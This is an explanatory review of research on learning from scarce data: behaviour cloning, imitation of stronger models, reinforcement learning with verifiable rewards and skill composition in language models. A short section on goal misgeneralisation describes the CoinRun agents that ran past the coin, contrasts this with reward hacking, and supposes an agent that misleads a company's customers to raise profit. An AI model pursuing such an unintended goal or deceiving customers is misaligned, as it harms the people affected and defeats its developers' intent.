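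The records could also mislead a learner about what the drug does. If patients with bacterial infections are sicker to begin with, those who took antibiotics may have recovered more slowly than the others even though the drug helped them. Yu shows that when the data omit something that affects both the demonstrator's actions and their results, no number of demonstrations is guaranteed to reveal the effects of those actions. Having the doctor label more cases would not help unless the learner also received the missing information. The same problem arises when a robot's cameras show less than its human operator can see.

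### Whether an imitator can surpass its source

Demonstrations also contain errors, and a clone learns to repeat them. If the courier takes the slower of two familiar routes on 30% of days, an ideal clone will do the same, and more data will only bring a real clone's rate closer to 30%. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis accordingly write that imitators are not generally meant to outperform their experts. This is a weaker claim than the common assumption that imitators cannot outperform them.

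Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this assumption with chess. They trained transformers with 50 million weights to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, which provided about a billion games. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models received the moves and the result of each game, but not the rules or a view of the board. The researchers rated each model on 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish.

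At a temperature close to zero, where a model nearly always plays its most probable move, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500. That put the first model about 500 points above the highest-rated players it had learned from, which corresponds to an expected score of about 95% against them. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues link this to a lack of diversity in its training games, but a limit in the network or its training could be another reason, since the other two models also stopped at about 1500.

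The temperature matters because a perfect clone of several players gives each move the average of the probabilities those players give it. If the clone samples from these probabilities, its expected result is also an average, so it can't beat the best player. If it always chooses the most probable move, the players in effect vote on each move. Suppose three players each know the best move in a different third of all positions and otherwise pick at random from ten moves.

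| Who chooses the move | Best move chosen |
|---|---|
| Any one of the three players | 40% |
| Clone that samples from its probabilities | 40% |
| Clone that plays its most probable move | 100% |

In every position, the clone gives the best move a probability of 40% and each other move less than 7%. A clone can surpass a single player in the same way if that player knows the best move but sometimes slips at random. In the chess experiment, most of the benefit came from large improvements in a small share of positions.

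Voting removes only errors that the demonstrators do not share. If 60% of them play the same bad move, the clone plays it 60% of the time at normal temperature and almost always at low temperature. Voting also can't find a good move that none of them plays.

Zhang and colleagues' theory also assumes that every demonstrator covers every situation. Chess players do not, because games soon reach positions that have never occurred before. The model must therefore have recognised similarities between positions to combine the players' knowledge. It learned to do this from a huge number of games, but a data-poor task may have only three demonstrations, and a vote among three can do little to cancel out mistakes. A learner that has practised on other tasks might recognise a mistake in one of the three, but it would be relying on its prior rather than on the combined knowledge of many demonstrators,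 as the chess model did.

Students also surpassed their noisy teachers in Sriraman and colleagues' experiments. In the addition task, a teacher with a 20% chance of error at each step gets through 31 steps correctly about once in 1,000 attempts, yet the students became perfect. Here the correct answer was still the teacher's most probable choice at each step until its first mistake, so the students recovered a skill that the teacher's random errors had hidden.

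### Copying a stronger language model

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined attempts to improve open language models by training them to imitate commercial ones such as ChatGPT. The resulting models followed instructions better and adopted ChatGPT's style, but they fell short on factual accuracy, programming and problem solving. Crowd workers who evaluated the models had trouble detecting these differences. The paper concluded that a company could keep its lead by building a stronger base model, because competitors could easily copy only the style of its answers.

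A likely reason is that every answer demonstrates the style, whereas a given fact may appear in one answer or none. The loss also does not distinguish style from substance. Joshi, Li and colleagues observe that a mathematics question can have millions of correct solutions that differ in method, wording and even spacing (*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, 2025). A learner needs to produce only one of them, but fine-tuning trains it to match how often the demonstrator would write each one.

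This can require far more data than learning what makes an answer correct. Suppose each of 100 questions has two correct answers. For each question, a demonstrator might always give the first answer, always give the second or alternate between them, so there are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, kinds of demonstrator who are never wrong. Joshi and colleagues prove that training of this sort can fail on new questions even when every demonstration is correct. They propose a method that instead assumes the standard of correctness comes from a limited list. The number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, however many correct answers each question has.

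Later distillation results show that the 2023 finding does not hold for all problem solving. In Sriraman and colleagues' addition task, small networks learned an exact procedure by cloning an accurate teacher. This was much easier than acquiring ChatGPT's knowledge of the world, because the task was narrow, the teacher's intermediate steps were visible and examples were plentiful. Their GSM-8K results are closer to the original question and suggest that imitation is weak partly because the student trains on fixed answers instead of having its own answers corrected. But each experiment trained and tested the student on only one kind of problem, so neither is evidence that imitation produces general skill.

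### Tasks that nobody has solved

Behaviour cloning needs a demonstrator, and for some tasks nobody can yet produce a correct solution. Solutions to easier versions of the task can sometimes partly replace the missing demonstrations. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that many demonstrators are algorithms too slow for large problems, and that a network trained on their solutions to small problems can sometimes handle much larger ones. The network has then learned a known method well enough to use it where the original algorithm is too slow.

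When no known method works, demonstrations may still reveal what people are trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal that best explains a demonstrator's behaviour, and a learner can then pursue that goal under new conditions, sometimes more successfully than the demonstrator did. But inferring the goal does not show how to reach it. The goal of Go is clear, but as Sun and van der Schaar point out, a program that starts with random moves almost never wins, so it gets little feedback to learn from. AlphaGo got past this stage by learning from human games, then became stronger than any of its demonstrators by playing against itself.

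## Learning from reward when solutions are missing

AlphaGo could surpass its human examples because the rules of Go determine who has won. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models similarly. A developer supplies problems and a program that checks answers, and the model learns from its own attempts. For a mathematics problem, the checker usually compares the model's final answer with a known one, and for a programming task, it runs the model's code on tests. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) points out that the need for a checker confines RLVR to fields such as mathematics and competitive programming, and proposes learning to reason from demonstrations instead.

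### From a group of attempts to an update

Let *x* be a problem, *y* an attempt by the model π with weights θ, and *r*(*x*, *y*) the reward, which is 1 if the checker accepts the attempt and 0 if it doesn't. RLVR adjusts the weights to maximise the average success rate:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big]$$

The most widely used algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), samples a group of attempts at each problem and compares them with one another. Attempt *i* gets the score

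$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where *r̄* is the average reward in the group and *s* is the standard deviation. GRPO then raises the probability of every token in the attempts with positive scores and lowers the probability of every token in the others. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, it scores 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect on the weights.

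All tokens in an attempt get the same score, even if some steps helped and others did harm. Pang and Wang (2026) show in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* that, with large groups of attempts, the average update credits each token, up to a scaling factor, with the change it makes to the probability of eventual success. Suppose a model starts with a 10% chance of solving a problem. A good substitution raises this to 40%, a clumsy step lowers it to 20%, and the remaining steps lead to the correct answer. The credits are +0.3, −0.2 and +0.8, which add up to 0.9, the reward of 1 minus the initial probability of 0.1. Training therefore tends to discourage the clumsy step, even though the checker scores only the final answer.

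### When every attempt fails

If all the attempts in a group fail, they all get the same reward, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The probability that at least one attempt succeeds depends strongly on how good the model already is.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of any success in 16 attempts |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% |

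Successful attempts can therefore be scarce in RLVR. A model can make as many attempts as the developer will pay for, but at a success rate of 0.1% it needs 1,000 on average to get one it can learn from. Long tasks can easily have success rates this low. A model that gets each of 20 necessary steps right 70% of the time completes the task in 0.08% of attempts.

Developers can get around this by starting with easier problems, training on demonstrations first or giving credit for partial success. Each requires some information about the task beyond whether an attempt succeeded.

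### Whether the model learns anything new

RLVR reinforces only what a model already does at least occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether it creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* per attempt, its expected pass@*k* on that problem is

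$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

Training can raise this measure for small *k* and lower it for large *k*, as in an invented example with two problems.

| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several models from the Qwen and Llama families, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as *k* grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the share of problems that a model with 32 billion weights solved within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points lower after RLVR. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. Six RLVR algorithms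 gave similar results. By contrast, when a small model learned from worked solutions by the stronger DeepSeek-R1, its scores rose at every *k*. Yue and colleagues concluded that a model's original abilities set an upper limit on what current RLVR can achieve.

One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts may get the right number by luck. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, had another model check the reasoning as well as the answer. They found that the untrained model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, and argued that RLVR does encourage correct reasoning, at least on the training problems. Yue and colleagues had also checked for luck, by reading the untrained model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right. They found at least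 one valid solution for 24 of them. They found the same for five of six problems from AIME, a competition with harder problems, but that sample is very small. Their programming results are stronger evidence, because code is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident.

Later studies suggest that models gain and lose abilities at the same time. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some that the model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but others became unsolvable and increasingly offset these gains. When training used only problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above its original level on difficult benchmarks. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that learning hard problems extends what a model can solve but makes it forget easy ones.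 It found little forgetting on tasks unlike the training data, so pass@*k* could rise there. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes a method for preserving a model's ability to solve problems it originally solved only occasionally, but tests it on only one family of models and two mathematics benchmarks.

The effect of RLVR also depends on the model's earlier training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning raised pass@32 when it started directly from a pretrained model, but improved only single-attempt accuracy when the model had already trained on correct solutions to the same questions. However, 32 attempts may be too few to reveal the reversal that Yue and colleagues found. On the other side of the dispute, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes the probabilities of a model's outputs but not its internal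 representation of arithmetic errors.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. If a model solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts, there is a 77% chance that it will fail all of 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 5%, one researcher could report a new ability and another could say that training strengthened an old one. Both would agree that RLVR alone does almost nothing for a task on which the model practically never succeeds. Many tasks with little data may be like this, unless the model has learned something relevant elsewhere.

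Even the gain in reliability has limits. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, found that RLVR raised a model's average accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 71.0% to 76.2%. But when they took the most common of 16 answers to each problem, the trained model scored 80.2% and the original 81.2%. On two harder competitions, the trained model did better by this measure too. They also rewarded a model when a second model could correctly complete its half-finished reasoning, which raised the score for the most common answer on MATH500 to 83.8%.

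### Training on a single problem

If RLVR mostly brings out abilities that a model already has, a handful of training problems might be enough. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, tried using just one. In this problem, the pressure of the wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind speed, and the model has to find the speed that produces a given pressure. They filled every batch with 128 copies of the problem and had the model attempt each copy eight times.

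The model, a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion weights specialised for mathematics, improved from 36.0% to 72.8% on MATH500. Training on a single geometry problem instead raised the score to 73.6%, matching the result of training on a set of 1,209 problems that included it. Training on the geometry problem also raised scores on two sets of science questions, from 48.0% to 55.8% and from 30.2% to 33.4%. The model solved the sail problem almost every time within 100 steps of training on it, but its scores on other problems kept improving for more than 1,000 further steps. It eventually began to surround its correct working on the sail problem with gibberish in several languages, while its answers to the test problems remained normal.

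The model's scores in number theory and geometry went up after training on the sail problem, which can't have taught it either subject. The model could already do the algebra the problem requires. In 58% of attempts before training, it answered 12.7, which is closer to the true value than the answer key's 12.8.

Much of the improvement came from learning to present answers properly. At first, only 60% of the model's responses on MATH500 put the final answer in the box where the checker expected it, and about 40% ended in repetition. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any answer that the checker could read, right or wrong, the score rose to about 65%. Rewarding only correct answers raised it about seven points higher, so better presentation explains only part of the improvement. Putting the sail problem and the model's own solution in the prompt, without any training, gave 59.0%.

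Results with deliberately wrong answer keys are consistent with this. The best score was 57.0% when the key was 4, an answer the model sometimes gave, and 64.4% when the key was 929725, which the model almost never produced. With the second key, the reward had almost no effect, and the improvement probably came from another part of the training objective that encourages varied outputs. A problem that was too hard for the model added only nine points, whereas most other problems added around 30. The sail problem also helped a Llama model with three billion weights much less, raising its score from 40.8% to 45.8%.

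Single-problem training is therefore good evidence that a model can have skills it doesn't reliably use and that very little data can bring them out, but weak evidence that a model could learn an unfamiliar task from one problem. The training also took a lot of computation. The sail problem's best average result came after 1,540 steps, or about 1.6 million attempts. To choose that problem, Wang and colleagues had first trained on all 1,209 problems and picked the one whose success rate varied most, although many lower-ranked problems worked nearly as well.

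### Whether reward generalises better than imitation

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on two tasks, each with a text version and an image version. In GeneralPoints, the model has to combine the values of four playing cards to make a target number. In V-IRL, it has to follow directions through city streets. They trained each model under one set of rules and tested it under another. For example, jacks, queens and kings might all count as 10 under one set and as 11, 12 and 13 under the other. What models learned through reinforcement learning carried over to the new rules and to images unlike those in training, whereas the fine-tuned models appeared to have memorised the training rules.

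The title overstates the contrast. Chu and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a model that already had some fine-tuning, because without it the model's output was too irregular for the rewards to help. Their result therefore compares reinforcement learning with further fine-tuning, both applied to a model that had already been fine-tuned.

The reason reward should help here is not obvious. If a king counts as 10 throughout training, a model that uses the rule in the prompt and one that has memorised "a king is 10" get the same reward. Reward may help because reinforcement learning works on answers the model already tends to give, so it disturbs the rest of the model's behaviour less. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* found that the model's internal features hardly changed during RLVR. Such small changes could explain both why the model keeps its general abilities and why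 it has trouble acquiring new ones.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast with a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. After fine-tuning on 5,000 worked mathematics solutions, its score on MATH500 fell from 71.6% to 65.8%, and its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 43.4% to 10.1%. RLVR on 5,000 mathematics problems instead raised the MATH500 score to 79.8% and left the science score unchanged. On AIME, though, the model scored almost the same with either method, 14.8% after fine-tuning and 14.3% after RLVR.

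Much of the difference may come from the choice of training data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) argues this for models that handle images and text, and proposes filtering the fine-tuning data to close the gap. RLVR does some filtering automatically, because problems that the model always or never solves have no effect on its weights. The same paper notes that small models can reason better after fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions than after reinforcement learning. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' findings for a model that learned from DeepSeek-R1. Imitation can teach a model methods it would never have found by itself, provided that a stronger model can already use them.

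### From one domain to another

For tasks with little data, it matters whether training with reward on other kinds of task improves performance. Most comparisons between domains change both the problems and the kind of reward, so they can't show which one made the difference. Yin and colleagues varied them separately. They took 5,000 prompts each from competition mathematics, questions in many academic subjects, and ordinary conversation. For the first two, they used either a checker or a reward model, which is a network trained on human preferences that scores a whole response without seeing a correct answer. They used only the reward model for conversation, which has no correct answers to check.

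| Training prompts | Reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Many subjects | Checker | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

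The choice of prompts and the type of reward made little difference to results in mathematics and programming. Training on conversation improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, except on AIME, where conversation training reached 11.7% and mathematics training reached 14.3%. Conversation improved most with a reward model and conversational prompts. More data did not make up for using a checker. A model from another project, trained with a checker on 230,000 questions from many subjects, scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2.

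These results could reflect broad transfer, but training could also have brought out abilities the model already had. Training on mathematics prompts that contained almost no programming raised the programming score by 24 points, and most of the gains in both subjects were present after 1,000 prompts. Better formatting explains little of the improvement in mathematics, because only 1.8% of the original model's responses had correct reasoning but a badly formatted answer. Yin and colleagues did not report the same check for programming. The model may also have learned something about what correct solutions look like from the reward model, which was trained on human judgements in many fields.

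Games are further from mathematics than conversation is, and a program can usually score them. Pang and Wang cite several projects in which training on games or puzzles improved results on other reasoning tests. In one of these, SPIRAL, a model plays zero-sum games against itself. The proposed explanation is that the model learns strategies, such as dividing a problem into cases, that are useful elsewhere.

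Training on Pang and Wang's own puzzles also improved mathematics scores to some extent. After training on puzzles about strings of digits, a model's average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 35.1% to 39.8%. With a different selection of the same kind of puzzle, the average reached only 35.9%. Small tests contributed a lot to these averages. On the 2025 AIME, for example, the scores of 3.3%, 10.0% and 0% correspond to one, three and no correct answers out of 30. If transfer varies this much with the choice of puzzles, the number of training environments a developer buys may matter less than which strategies those environments reward.

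### A strategy that did not carry over

Pang and Wang designed their puzzles to show which strategy a model uses as well as whether it succeeds. Each puzzle gives the model the source code of a function and one of its outputs, and asks for several different inputs that produce this output. One function replaces each digit with its distance from the next digit, with the first digit following the last. If the output is 22, a model can work out from the code that the digits of a two-digit input must differ by two, and then give inputs such as 20, 31 and 42. Pang and Wang call this derivation. The alternative is enumeration, in which the model guesses whole strings and tests them one by one.

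Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion weights, was trained on 50,000 puzzles built from 18 functions, with 16 attempts per puzzle. In each puzzle, the model was given an output of four to six digits and had to find two inputs. On six functions not seen in training, it got about 90% right and used derivation in 85% of its responses. It had therefore learned a suitable method and could apply it to new functions of the same type.

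Pang and Wang then made the puzzles harder in several ways. When they asked for three to six inputs, accuracy stayed above 80%. The largest change was a switch to functions whose outputs are one digit longer or shorter than their inputs, where accuracy fell to 6% and the model used derivation in only 48% of its responses. In most failures on the harder puzzles, the model kept guessing until it reached its length limit.

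They then trained a second model on an equal mixture of the original puzzles and puzzles with exactly one solution. A typical function of the new type reverses the string and adds 1 to every digit. On the functions that change the length, this model used derivation in 92% of its responses and got 25% right. In two repeat runs, accuracy was between 4% and 6% without the one-solution puzzles and between 18% and 22% with them. Accuracy on puzzles like the original ones was nearly the same with both kinds of training, so testing only on those would not have revealed the difference.

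The improvement is surprising because the test puzzles require several solutions, and puzzles with only one are less like them. Pang and Wang's explanation is that guessing earns less reward when there is only one solution. With the distance function, 16 of the 100 possible two-digit inputs give the output 22, so a random guess has a 16% chance of success. With the function that reverses the string and adds 1, the chance is 1%. Derivation therefore has a larger advantage in reward over guessing, and RLVR reinforces it more strongly. Consistent with this, the model also derived solutions more often when they shortened the permitted responses or restricted the digits it could use. Adding more functions of the original type did not help, so greater variety alone does not explain the result.

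The first model seems to have chosen its strategy too early. A simple classifier could predict the strategy better than chance from the model's internal activity before the model had written any reasoning about the function. For the second model, the classifier could do this only after the model had analysed the function.

The change in strategy explains only part of the recovery. The share of responses that used derivation roughly doubled, which would have raised accuracy from 6% to at most about 12% if derivation had succeeded as often as before. The second model must therefore also have carried out its derivations better, though it still failed most of the time, often because of arithmetic errors. Training on three one-solution puzzles for every original puzzle led to even more derivation but lower accuracy, partly because the model had less practice in finding several solutions.

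The experiment shows that training with reward does not always produce general skills. It gives less evidence about how often this kind of collapse happens, because Pang and Wang chose a model for which the puzzles were neither too hard nor too easy. On the original type of puzzle, a Llama model reached only 27.1% after training and a newer Qwen model reached 97.8% after just 20 steps, so they used neither for the main comparison.

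### When the skill carries over but the goal does not

In Pang and Wang's experiment, the model still searched for valid inputs but no longer used a good method. Goal misgeneralisation is the opposite failure, in which a system remains competent under new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its developers intended.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout, unlike in reward hacking, where a system exploits a flaw in how its developers measure success.

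Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same reward in training. Like the wrong rules discussed earlier, the unintended goal survived the examples. It passed each level with probability 1, so no number of similar levels could have eliminated it. Levels with the coin in other places would have distinguished the two goals, but developers can add such levels only if they realise that the agent might confuse the goals.

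When a task has little data, developers may have few chances to notice that an agent has learned the wrong goal before it matters. Suppose an agent learns to manage simulated companies in which satisfied customers always bring higher profits. It could learn to pursue either satisfaction or profit and do equally well. Suppose it then runs a real company that can make more money by misleading its customers. Its skill at planning and persuasion may carry over perfectly, and if it had learned to pursue profit, it would use that skill to mislead them.

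## Combining known skills in new ways

Composition means solving a new task by combining skills that were learned separately. Training with reward barely improves a model on a task it almost never completes, even if the model can do each step on its own. A model that could combine its skills might still complete the task.

Composition is especially useful when data are scarce, because combinations quickly outnumber skills. Twenty skills can form 20³ = 8,000 ordered chains of three. Providing three solved examples of every chain would take 24,000 examples, while providing three of every skill would take only 60.

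*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) introduced SCAN, a well-known test of this ability in which a network has to translate short commands into actions. For example, it might learn "jump", "walk" and "walk twice" and then have to carry out "jump twice". The recurrent networks of the time often failed at such recombinations. The skills in SCAN correspond to words, but *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the skills in a reasoning task are harder to identify, which makes it harder to test whether a model can combine them.

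### Longer problems and new combinations

A pupil who has learned to add five numbers and then adds ten is solving a longer problem but not combining skills in a new way. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) test these two abilities separately. They count a problem as composition only if it combines known operations in a new way and is no larger than the problems in training.

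One study used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player must reach a target by using each given number once. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4, which has the pattern A × B × C + D. The study trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, from 1.5 to 7 billion weights, with rewards on puzzles of three or four numbers. Given 32 attempts per puzzle, the trained models solved 68% to 75% of puzzles with five numbers and 41% to 45% of those with six.

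To test composition, Park and colleagues removed the pattern A ÷ B + C from training, along with every four-number pattern built on it. Before this training, the smallest model could write such expressions but very rarely used them to solve a puzzle. As it trained on the other patterns, it learned to use the missing ones correctly, first with three numbers and then with four. The model had probably seen many such expressions in its original training text, so it mainly learned when to use them.

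Some combinations remained harder than others. In 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24, the model has to write "8 ÷" before the expression it is dividing by. The smallest model averaged 61% accuracy when dividing one number by an expression containing the other three, 77% when dividing a three-number expression by one number, and 88% when dividing one pair by another. The order was the same for the largest model, but the gaps were smaller.

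### Practising skills one at a time

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a problem must require two skills together, not just one after the other. In one example, the training problems cover greatest common divisors of whole numbers and real roots of polynomials, and the new problem is to find the greatest common divisor of the polynomials *x*⁵ + *x*³ − *x*² − 1 and *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4. These factorise as (*x*² + 1)(*x*³ − 1) and (*x*² + 1)(*x*² − 4), so the answer is *x*² + 1. This has no real roots, so a model that looked only for real roots the two polynomials share would miss it.

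Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards on 1,000 problems that each required one of two skills, then tested it on problems that required both. Accuracy on the single skills often exceeded 69%, and on one geometry skill it rose nearly 70 percentage points from 13%. On the combined problems, accuracy usually rose by about six points or less, and it did not improve on problems that combined common divisors with polynomial roots.

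Weak individual skills partly explain why combining them produced small gains. Accuracy on one pattern-matching skill reached only 22%, so combinations that relied on it would often fail. But two skills that each work 69% of the time would both work on about 48% of problems if their failures were independent, so larger gains seemed possible. The best two pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points, but these gains shrank considerably when Sun and colleagues replaced either skill in a pair with a similar one.

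Other test problems needed a new kind of solution. In training, the model might work through cases to count the five-letter words made from three c's, two a's and two t's. In the test, it has *n* − 1 copies of each of three letters and must count the words of length *n*. The quick way is to take all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that repeat one letter *n* times. Accuracy on such problems often stayed at 0% after training. In one setting where the untrained model had reached 70%, training lowered its accuracy by 30 points.

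A study by He and colleagues compared training on single skills with training on combinations of them, using tasks about data structures such as lists and search trees. A single-skill task might be to insert one item into a list, and a combined task might be to carry out a series of insertions and deletions and give the final list. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each kind of task, using small problems, and tested both copies on problems up to three times as large.

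Training on combined tasks improved performance on both single operations and combined tasks. Training on single operations improved performance on those operations but brought little or no gain on mixed series of insertions and deletions. The gap was widest on tasks that require merging separate lines of work, where the model trained on single steps was almost perfect at single steps, but its accuracy on combined tasks soon fell to nearly zero. A Llama model and an OLMo model gave similar results on the mixed series.

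Both copies trained for the same number of steps, but the copy trained on combined tasks had more practice because each of those tasks uses a skill several times. The extra practice can't explain the result for merging tasks, where single steps were already easy for both copies. In a small trial with requests for software tools, practice with one tool call per request also did not prepare the model well for requests that required several.

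He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound on the probability of failing a combined task:

$$P(\text{failure}) \le C\,\varepsilon$$

Here ε is the model's error rate on single-step training tasks. For each kind of step, we can divide the average number of times it occurs in a correct run by its share of the training tasks. *C* is the largest result. For example, a correct run might have 18 ordinary steps and two that follow a switch between skills. If the training tasks contain the two kinds in the same proportions, 90% and 10%, then *C* is 20, and an error rate of 1% limits the failure rate to 20%. If steps after a switch make up only 1% of the training tasks, *C* is 2/0.01 = 200, and the same error rate gives a limit of 200%, which guarantees nothing because a failure rate can't exceed 100%.

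If a mistake in the first step ruins the whole task, a model can't fail at first steps more often than it fails at whole tasks. A model that does well on combined tasks therefore also does well on single steps like those that begin them.

### Practising some combinations

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported a more hopeful result in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to compose string functions it already knows. For instance, a model that knows how to reverse a string and how to double each letter might learn to reverse a string and then double each letter of the result. Unlike the models in OMEGA, this model received rewards for solving combined problems.

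In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) report a result that they say is in tension with this one. They used arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10 that wraps around at 11, and gave each number an arbitrary new name so that the model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, could rely less on arithmetic it already knew. Some problems give a starting number and a list of steps and ask for the result. Others give the result and ask for the starting number. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 2,048 worked solutions to short problems, then trained it with rewards on longer ones.

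The worked solutions worked either forwards from the start or backwards from the result. When the fine-tuning data mixed the two methods at random, reward training raised accuracy on the longer problems from 47.0% to 95.7%, mostly because the model learned which method suited which problem. When the data contained only the forward method, the model did not learn the backward one through reward training, and its accuracy on problems that ask for the starting number stayed at about 11%.

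They found something similar for combined problems, in which each part requires the answer to the previous one. Reward training brought large gains on problems with three to five parts if the fine-tuning data included some two-part problems. Without those two-part problems, it brought no gains, although the model could already solve each kind of part separately.

In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) combine two ordinary mathematics problems into one by making a number in the second depend on the answer to the first. For example, suppose the answer to the first problem is 7 and the second problem contains the number 1. The combined problem calls the first answer *X*, replaces the 1 with *Y*, and adds a sentence stating that *Y* is 6 less than *X*.

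Researchers trained Qwen3 models with rewards on about 199,000 pairs of problems, made from 12,000 single problems. On three-part problems, the four-billion-weight model averaged 69.4% after training on the pairs and 40.3% after training on the single problems. The 14-billion-weight model scored 80.4% and 70.1% respectively. If a model is equally likely to solve each part, independently of the others, the smaller model's gain corresponds to a rise from 74% to 89% per part. Some of the improvement may therefore come from solving each part more reliably rather than from connecting the parts better.

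Two control experiments suggest that the connection matters. After training on 12,000 connected pairs, the four-billion-weight model averaged 30.3% over six ordinary benchmarks, compared with 28.1% after training on single problems. The average was 24.8% when Xu and colleagues placed the same two problems side by side without connecting them, and 28.0% when they supplied the intermediate answer.

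The model improved on new combinations after practising only a small fraction of the possible ones, which is encouraging for tasks with little data. The 12,000 problems could form about 144 million ordered pairs, and even the larger training set contained only about one in 720 of them.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Model | Tasks rewarded in training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
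| Sun and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Two skills, separately | Problems that require both | Usually a gain of six points or less |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Single operations | Mixed series of operations | Little or no gain |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Short mixed series | Longer mixed series | Clear gain |
| Park and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Puzzles without one family of patterns | Puzzles with that family | Model learned the missing patterns |
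| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned without combined problems | Problems with three to five parts | New problems of the same kind | No gain |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | The same, fine-tuned with some two-part problems | Problems with three to five parts | New problems of the same kind | Large gain |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Two-part problems | Three-part problems | 69%, against 40% after training on single problems |

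Differences in what the experiments rewarded explain much of their disagreement. In the first two rows, the model practised only single skills and hardly improved at combining them. In most of the others, it practised some combinations and got better at different or longer ones. The findings of Yuan and colleagues fit this pattern, so they don't really conflict with OMEGA.

These results conflict with Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiment, in which rewarding a model for solving combined problems had no effect. Model size probably doesn't explain the difference, since Park and colleagues obtained new combinations from a model of the same family and size. A more likely explanation is the model's earlier training. Countdown uses ordinary arithmetic, and the web text used to train models includes many calculations in which one result feeds into the next. Krishnamurthy and colleagues disguised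 the arithmetic and then repeatedly fine-tuned the model on a narrow set of solutions, which may have made it harder for the model to use anything it had learned from such calculations.

Two observations by Xu and colleagues support this explanation. In one pair of models, reward training on ordinary problems had raised accuracy on combined problems by 6.6 points, so some ability to chain problems was already present. Their model also improved somewhat when its reward training started directly with three-part problems, so skipping the two-part stage does not by itself prevent a well-prepared model from learning.

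Lucky guesses may have added to the difficulty in *Select and Improve*. The training compared eight attempts per problem, and there were only 11 possible answers, so a model that guessed every time would get at least one answer right on about 53% of problems. The reward would then reinforce any faulty reasoning that came before the correct guess. Reward training on two-part problems, with no two-part examples in the fine-tuning, would help show whether the model needs worked examples or just easier problems to start with.

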